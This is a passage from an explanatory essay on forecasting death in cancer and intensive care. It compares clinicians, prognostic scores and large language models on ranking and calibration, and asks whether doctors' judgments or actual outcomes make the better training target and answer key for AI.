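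Few scores have been tested in this way. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* (Medlock, Vivat and colleagues, 2026) identified 77 models for predicting death within a year or less. Researchers had tested 35 of them on new groups of patients, mostly only once and in one country. The review, which searched up to August 2025, found no study of whether using any of the 77 changed decisions or outcomes. It did not count the Pennsylvania trials, perhaps because it covered only advanced, incurable cancer.

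Some clinicians want a score even if it forecasts no better than they do. Several of the 32 health professionals interviewed for PiPS2 said that PiPS would give them more confidence in their predictions and make them readier to discuss survival with patients. A palliative care consultant thought it would help persuade hospital colleagues that a patient had only weeks left. These benefits depend on the forecast being right, and PiPS-B put about four patients in ten in the wrong category. A doctor who trusts it more than that record justifies could give a family false certainty.

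## Should clinicians' judgment be the standard for AI?

Anyone can ask a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, how long a patient is likely to live. Developers could use clinicians' forecasts as a training target for the model to copy, as an answer key, where agreement with clinicians counts as success, or as a benchmark, where both clinicians and the model are scored against what happened to the patients. If clinicians rank patients well but misstate their risk, their forecasts can be a demanding benchmark but a poor answer key.

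### How well do language models forecast death?

The largest test so far covers about 23,000 American patients with one of five cancers. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) turned each patient's record (age, stage, mutations and so on) into a paragraph of text and asked an LLM for the probability that the patient would be alive at each six-month mark up to ten years. They call this method Survprompt, and their main results are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared it with a random survival forest, a statistical model trained on other patients from the same databases.

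GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates of survival time were nearly as good as the trained model's for several cancers. For lung cancer in one database, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the trained model. It was more accurate than the trained model for prostate cancer in that database (5.5 years compared with 6.6) and less accurate for colorectal cancer in the other (7.7 compared with 6.5).

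A similar average error doesn't show that a model can tell which patients will die sooner. If survival times follow an exponential distribution, a doctor who predicts the correct median for every patient will be wrong by one median survival time on average. Giving every lung cancer patient the same well-chosen figure could therefore produce a respectable average error. Also, about half of the lung cancer patients in the first database were still alive when the records ended, so the researchers had to estimate when they would die.

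The trained model ranked patients better in all ten groups (five cancers in two databases). For prostate cancer in the first database, GPT-5.6 Sol had a C-index of 0.75 and the trained model had 0.82. The C-index, which extends the AUROC to survival times, is the chance that, of two patients, the one who died sooner had the worse forecast.

GPT-5.6 Sol also underestimated long-term survival. Its average predicted survival was close to actual survival for the first three to five years and then fell below it. The paper's results section reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a calibration test in all ten groups, but the discussion reports that it passed in two, colorectal and prostate cancer in the second database. The supplementary table lists P values below 0.001 for both, so the discussion seems to be wrong. Like the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, this test doesn't measure the size of the error, and with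 thousands of patients it can detect a small one. However, the trained model passed in all five groups from the smaller database, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

No clinicians made forecasts for these patients, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better or worse than an oncologist.

### Good ranking and far too many deaths

*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a University of Chicago study, separates ranking from calibration more clearly. The researchers gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, the hospital discharge summaries of people with any of 11 types of cancer and had it choose between one word for survival beyond 90 days and another for death. The risk score was the probability the model assigned to the word for death. They tested two wordings of the question and also tried adding the summaries and outcomes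 of five other patients as examples.

| Prompt | Patients predicted to die | AUROC | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 69% | 0.83 | 47% |
| Different wording | 36% | 0.86 | 75% |
| With five random patients | 18% | 0.81 | 83% |
| With five similar patients | 18% | 0.82 | 83% |

About 16% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everybody would have been right about 84% of the time. The examples brought the number of predicted deaths close to the actual number, but made the ranking slightly worse than the same wording without examples.

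The examples also improved the model's Brier score, from 0.227 to 0.144. But based on the death rates for the 11 cancers, forecasting the average death rate for each cancer would have scored about 0.13. So although the model ranked patients well, it scored worse than a forecast that used only each patient's type of cancer.

Zhan and colleagues found that the model's answers followed the number of deaths among the examples, even when the researchers chose the examples at random. A patient's forecast could rise because the prompt happened to include two deaths instead of one. The examples therefore gave the model a rough base rate that differed between patients, which helps explain why the ranking got worse.

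Models from OpenAI have also ranked patients well but overestimated their risk of death. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.3 Instant 18 facts about each of 435 intensive care patients with a brain haemorrhage, of whom 20% died in hospital. Its AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.91 for a model trained on other patients from the same hospitals.

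Kuo and colleagues did not test calibration, but their results imply that GPT-5.3 Instant gave about 54% of the patients a risk of death of at least 50%, so its average forecast must have been at least 27%. When the prompt included examples, all of them patients who had died, the share rose to about 69%. This fits the Chicago finding that a model's answers shift toward the outcomes in its examples.

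Older models made similar errors. In *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management*, GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.89 for death within 90 days. Its average forecast was 55.1% for patients who died and 31.5% for those who survived. Its overall average forecast would match the death rate only if about 41% of the patients had died, which would be unusually high for this type of stroke. *Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit* reports that four LLMs classified more of 70 patients as high-risk than the APACHE II severity score did.

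These errors resemble those of Dr Foster, who judged patients by their warning signs and ignored how few of them die. A discharge summary for someone with cancer contains many alarming details, and the prompt doesn't usually include the survival rate for such patients. Nobody has shown that this causes the errors, and it may not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol underestimates long-term survival.

LLMs can also give different answers to the same question. *GPT-based prediction of short-term survival following decompressive hemicraniectomy* asked GPT-4 models three times whether each patient would survive to leave hospital after brain surgery for a severe stroke, and the models gave conflicting answers for 18–30% of patients. GPT-5.6 Sol was more consistent. Its estimates for the same patient typically varied by about three months over three runs.

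### Comparisons with doctors

Few studies have compared LLMs' forecasts of death with doctors' forecasts for the same patients. The review *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* notes that a study of GPT-4 Turbo did not include such a comparison.

One study that did make the comparison is López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*. They trained a model on the records and heart tracings of intensive care patients, then compared it with four clinicians, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a sample of cases. The tasks included predicting death in hospital, and the trained model did better overall than the clinicians or the LLMs. Seeing its predictions improved the clinicians' Youden index by 12% and the LLMs' by 16% on average. (The Youden index is sensitivity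 plus specificity minus 1.)

Four clinicians are too few to represent intensive care doctors in general. The cases came from a database, so the clinicians could not examine the patients. The Youden index depends only on yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't measure whether anyone's probabilities were calibrated.

*From Clinical Judgment to Large Language Models* is a larger comparison, but it covers emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions within 30 days rather than deaths. Researchers used GPT-5 to turn 404 patients' records into short written cases. Thirty-five physicians and eight LLMs judged these cases, while a model trained on health records used the original data.

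| | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model trained on records | 0.79 |
| Best LLMs | 0.74 |
| Physicians, pooled | 0.65 |
| Individual physicians | 0.55 to 0.83 |

Three of the 35 physicians did better than the trained model. Some of them may have been lucky, since the best of 35 scores usually overstates the skill of the person who earned it. The physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right (correlation 0.07), while the trained model's confidence was weakly but clearly related to whether it was right (0.21).

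The best-known recent comparison of an LLM with doctors includes a test of probability estimates, but for diagnosis rather than death. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on five primary care cases for which 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had already estimated the chance of a disease before and after a test result. The model performed about as well as the older GPT-4 on most of the cases, but its estimate for heart disease after the test result was much closer to the reference answer than GPT-4's or the clinicians'.

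The clinicians' answers varied far more than the models' did. But in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a preprint of the same work, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) ran o1-preview 100 times on each case. That is like asking one doctor the same question 100 times, so less variation is expected and doesn't make the answers more accurate. An expert panel used published studies to set the reference answers, which ties them to real patients more closely than the panel's opinion alone would. Five cases are still too few to show how well anyone's probabilities match outcomes.

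### Which doctors does a model have to match?

An AI that "matches physicians" can have very different levels of skill. The review *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted which patients on high-flow oxygen would need a breathing tube within 48 hours. GPT-4's AUROC was 0.82, about the same as specialists' but much higher than the 0.66 for other doctors. The standard also depends on how confident the physicians are. In Philadelphia, physicians' forecasts of death within six months had an AUROC of 0.76 overall and 0.90 when they were confident. A model with an AUROC of 0.80 would have beaten their forecasts as a whole but not their confident ones.

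Pooling physicians' forecasts can make them look better or worse, depending on how researchers do it. Suppose Dr Khan gives a 10% risk to patients who live and 30% to patients who die, while Dr Lewis gives 50% and 80%. Each doctor ranks their own patients perfectly, for an AUROC of 1. If they see different patients and a researcher puts all their forecasts in one list, Khan's dying patients (30%) rank below Lewis's survivors (50%). If each doctor has equal numbers of survivors and deaths, and both see the same number of patients, the AUROC falls to 0.75.

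If both doctors see every patient and the researcher averages their forecasts, patients who live get 30% and patients who die get 55%, so the AUROC stays at 1.0. Averaging can also cancel out individual doctors' mistakes. If the pooled AUROC of 0.65 for hospital admissions came from a single list, it probably understates how well a typical physician ranked patients, and the average of several physicians' forecasts might have come closer to the LLMs.

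Physicians and models also need the same information for a fair comparison. The physicians in that study read cases written by GPT-5, while the trained model used the original records, which may have contained details that GPT-5 left out. The LLMs read the same cases as the physicians, so their lead is easier to interpret. But the comparison tests only how well physicians forecast from short written cases, which leave out what they would notice at the bedside.

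A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know whether the model forecasts death more accurately than the doctors who currently do so with the information they normally have. A developer who claims that a model surpasses medical expertise should compare it with the average forecast of several specialists.

### What would a model learn by copying doctors?

The main objection to training a model on doctors' forecasts is that the model will learn the errors doctors share. Suppose a certain kind of patient has a 20% risk of death, but doctors' forecasts average 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A model trained on many of these forecasts will learn to predict 30%.

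The model will still forecast better than most of the doctors it copies, because training averages out the differences between them, as pooling forecasts does. Only their shared error remains, so the model's expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than if it had stated the true risk, compared with 0.05 worse for a typical doctor. A developer could truthfully report that the model outperforms doctors, even though it overstates the risk by as much as they do on average.

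Training an AI on whether patients died avoids the error that clinicians share, but each outcome gives little information. A patient with a 20% risk of death either dies or lives, so an estimate of the risk from that one outcome has an expected squared error of 0.16. The table shows how the error falls as the training data include more patients of the same kind, each with one doctor's forecast.

| Similar patients | Error if the model learns from forecasts | Error if it learns from deaths |
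|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 12 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

In this example, doctors' forecasts are a better target than actual deaths only when there are fewer than 12 similar patients. The threshold would be higher if doctors shared a smaller error. The advantage of forecasts when there are few patients is the best argument for learning from experts, and it applies mainly to rare diseases and new treatments, because hospital databases hold thousands of outcomes for common illnesses.

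Developers can also train an LLM directly on outcomes. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) reports a C-index of 0.784 for one such model in intensive care, compared with 0.746 for SAPS II, a standard severity score. The direct way to compare the two approaches would be to train one model on doctors' forecasts and another on deaths, using the same patients, but none of the studies described here did this.

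The study of hospital admissions offers indirect evidence that agreeing with physicians is different from forecasting well. The LLMs' judgments had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.65 with the physicians', while the trained model, which forecast best, had a correlation of only 0.37. Selecting the model that agreed most with physicians would have meant selecting a less accurate one. However, the LLMs and the physicians had read the same written cases, which would make their answers more alike even if they reasoned differently.

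General-purpose LLMs can make different errors from doctors. GPT-5.6 Sol was pessimistic about people with cancer, whereas doctors who refer cancer patients to hospices tend to be optimistic. LLMs learn from textbooks and published survival figures as well as from what doctors write, and some of those figures may be out of date.

### Can arithmetic fix a model's forecasts?

A model that ranks patients well but gives inaccurate risks has the same problem as Dr Adams and can be corrected in the same way. López Alcaraz and colleagues adjusted their model's forecasts with isotonic regression, which changes the probabilities but never reverses the order of two patients. The adjusted probabilities were close to the observed frequencies.

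The Chicago study suggests that Qwen3-8B needed this kind of correction more than it needed better ranking. Zhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state, using the outcomes of about 8,000 patients, but its AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the model's own answers. The answers therefore already contained most of the information about who would die, even though the model predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred.

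Zhan and colleagues moved the cut-offs for predicting death but did not convert the scores into calibrated probabilities. The cut-offs that produced the most correct answers raised accuracy from 75% to 86.5%, but the model then predicted death for only 9% of patients, although 16% died. A hospital trying to find patients who need a conversation about palliative care would be worse off with these cut-offs.

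A correction stays valid only while the forecasts keep the same errors. After one question was reworded, Qwen3-8B predicted death for 36% of patients instead of 69%, so a correction fitted to one wording would be badly wrong for the other. Kuo and colleagues used ChatGPT's website, which did not show the exact model version, so later users could not be sure of getting the same one. A hospital would have to use a fixed model and prompt, and recheck the correction whenever it changed either. It would also need records of enough local deaths to fit the correction.

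Doctors' errors can change too, and staff leave and are replaced. A hospital can run a fixed model on thousands of old records in a few days, while one doctor may need ten years to make enough forecasts for a precise calibration curve. Being able to check a model's calibration quickly is an advantage over clinicians, even if the model's raw forecasts are worse.

### Are deaths a fair answer key?

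Deaths are a useful standard for judging forecasts because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the forecast. But doctors' forecasts influence treatment, which affects whether patients die.

If doctors at the hospitals in the brain haemorrhage study withdrew life support from most patients in a deep coma, a model trained on the deaths would learn that nearly everyone in a deep coma dies. It would copy the doctors' pessimism even without being trained on their forecasts. The trained model's higher AUROC (0.91 against 0.87) could come partly from predicting the doctors' decisions better. Kuo and colleagues do not report how many of the deaths followed withdrawal of life support.

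Outcomes can reveal errors in doctors' forecasts even where treatment follows the forecast, which is a reason to prefer them to judgments as a standard. Among the British patients with lung disease who were given about a 3% chance of survival, 36% lived. If the doctors' forecasts had been the standard, an AI's estimate of 3% would have counted as correct.

The choice between clinicians' judgment and actual deaths as the standard matters less where treatment can't change the result much. For a hospice patient in the last days of life, a forecast may affect where the patient dies and who is there, but it will hardly affect the date. Actual deaths are therefore a better standard for forecasts in hospices than in intensive care.

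### What clinicians know that the records leave out

The strongest evidence for using clinicians' judgment is that it improves models, as it did in SUPPORT. LLMs that read medical notes already use some of this judgment. In the Chicago study, many discharge summaries included a note that the patient was going to a hospice, which usually means that a doctor expected the patient to die soon. Of the 176 test patients with this note, 149 died within 90 days. Without these patients, the AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.840. Other remarks in the summaries, such as a doctor's comment that the outlook was poor, may also have helped the model. A model that works well on experienced doctors' notes could do worse if those doctors stopped recording what they thought.

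This doesn't justify training a model to copy clinicians. In SUPPORT, the doctor's estimate was one input to a formula fitted to patients' actual survival. Such a formula can remove a doctor's consistent errors, as it did for Dr Jensen.

Seeing a clinician's reasoning can also make an LLM's answers better or worse. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight LLMs on 61 difficult diagnostic cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. Reasoning that included the correct diagnosis raised the share of answers containing it by 20 percentage points on average. Reasoning that left it out lowered the share by 5 points on average, and by 30 points for GPT-4o. These shifts occurred even though the researchers had told the models to do their own analysis.

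Some of the improvement came from repeating the clinician's list. If LLMs treat forecasts of death the same way, showing a model the doctor's percentage before it answers would make the two forecasts less independent, so averaging them would remove less error. Obtaining the forecasts separately and combining them with a formula fitted to past outcomes would be safer. Lopez and colleagues also found that telling the model the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to misleading reasoning in the three models they tested this way.

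Clinicians also remain a necessary benchmark. PiPS-B had a good AUROC, but only the comparison in PiPS2 showed that it was no more accurate than doctors and nurses. The Survprompt study lacks such a comparison. Clinicians can serve as a benchmark even when their forecasts are wrong, because both their forecasts and the AI's are scored against patients' actual survival.

### When no outcome ever arrives

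Many medical judgments can't be checked against an outcome the way a survival forecast can be checked against the date of death. Nobody can observe whether a patient would have lived if treatment had continued, or whether a doctor explained a prognosis as well as possible. Expert judgment may be the only standard available for these questions.

Even the cause of a death can be impossible to confirm. In Sierra Leone, many people die outside hospital, so researchers interview the family about the symptoms, which is called a verbal autopsy, and physicians then assign a cause. *Computer assisted verbal autopsy* (Wen, Assalif and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs with physicians on 6,939 such deaths and found that GPT-5's concordance with the physicians was 0.71. If GPT-5 and a physician disagreed about a death, there was no way to tell which was right.

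One way to interpret such a figure is to compare it with how much physicians agree with each other. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, five physicians reviewed emergency department cases for diagnoses that colleagues had missed. Their agreement averaged 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model that agreed with them least averaged 0.31. A model that reached 0.78 would agree with the physicians about as much as they agreed with each other.

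Agreement with doctors can't reveal an error that all of them share. Suppose a group of patients has a 10% risk of death and every doctor estimates 30%. A model that also estimates 30% will agree with them perfectly, while a model that estimates 10% will appear to be wrong. If researchers scored both models against observed deaths, the second would have the better expected Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.13 (lower is better).

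Researchers sometimes score models by their agreement with clinicians even when a useful outcome exists. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the decisions of intensive care doctors in Istanbul. If a patient dies or returns to intensive care soon after discharge, that is some evidence that the discharge came too early. Outcomes don't provide similar evidence about the patients doctors kept in, who might have done just as well on a ward.

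Experts can also combine their judgments into an answer key. Brodeur and colleagues used five cases about how to treat patients, with a scoring guide that drew on 25 physicians. The median score was 89% for o1-preview and 34% for physicians using their usual resources, so o1-preview's answers were much closer to the panel's than a typical physician's were. A combined key is probably better than one physician's opinion because it averages out individual mistakes, but a model can't raise its score by being right where the panel is wrong.

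Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use one LLM to mark the output of another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of this practice. Agreement between AI graders and human experts was often moderate to strong, but it varied widely between tasks. AI graders can favour longer answers, the first of two answers, or answers from related models. Li and colleagues also warn that a grader may share weaknesses with the model it marks.

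An AI grader chosen for its agreement with physicians will also share their errors. If physicians approve of a prognosis that is too hopeful, the grader will tend to approve of it too. A developer who then trains a model on the grader's marks will indirectly teach it to copy physicians, and the high agreement will make this look like good practice.

Researchers could partly check the judgment of physicians and AI graders using old cases in which the date of death is known but hidden from the graders. Both would grade two forecasts for each patient, one of "weeks" and one of "months". If they usually grade "months" higher for patients who died within weeks, they probably favor overly hopeful forecasts on similar questions too. The test cases would need to resemble the cases whose outcomes are unknown, because doctors err in opposite directions in hospices and intensive care.

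This could work for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, for example. The Pittsburgh experts' estimates of whether patients would have recovered with continued treatment cannot be checked, because treatment was stopped. But experts could first make forecasts for patients like those in the German study, whose doctors had not withdrawn life support early. The experts would see only the early records and would not know what happened. Developers could then compare the forecasts with the outcomes to learn how far to trust, or correct, the same experts' judgments about patients whose treatment was stopped.
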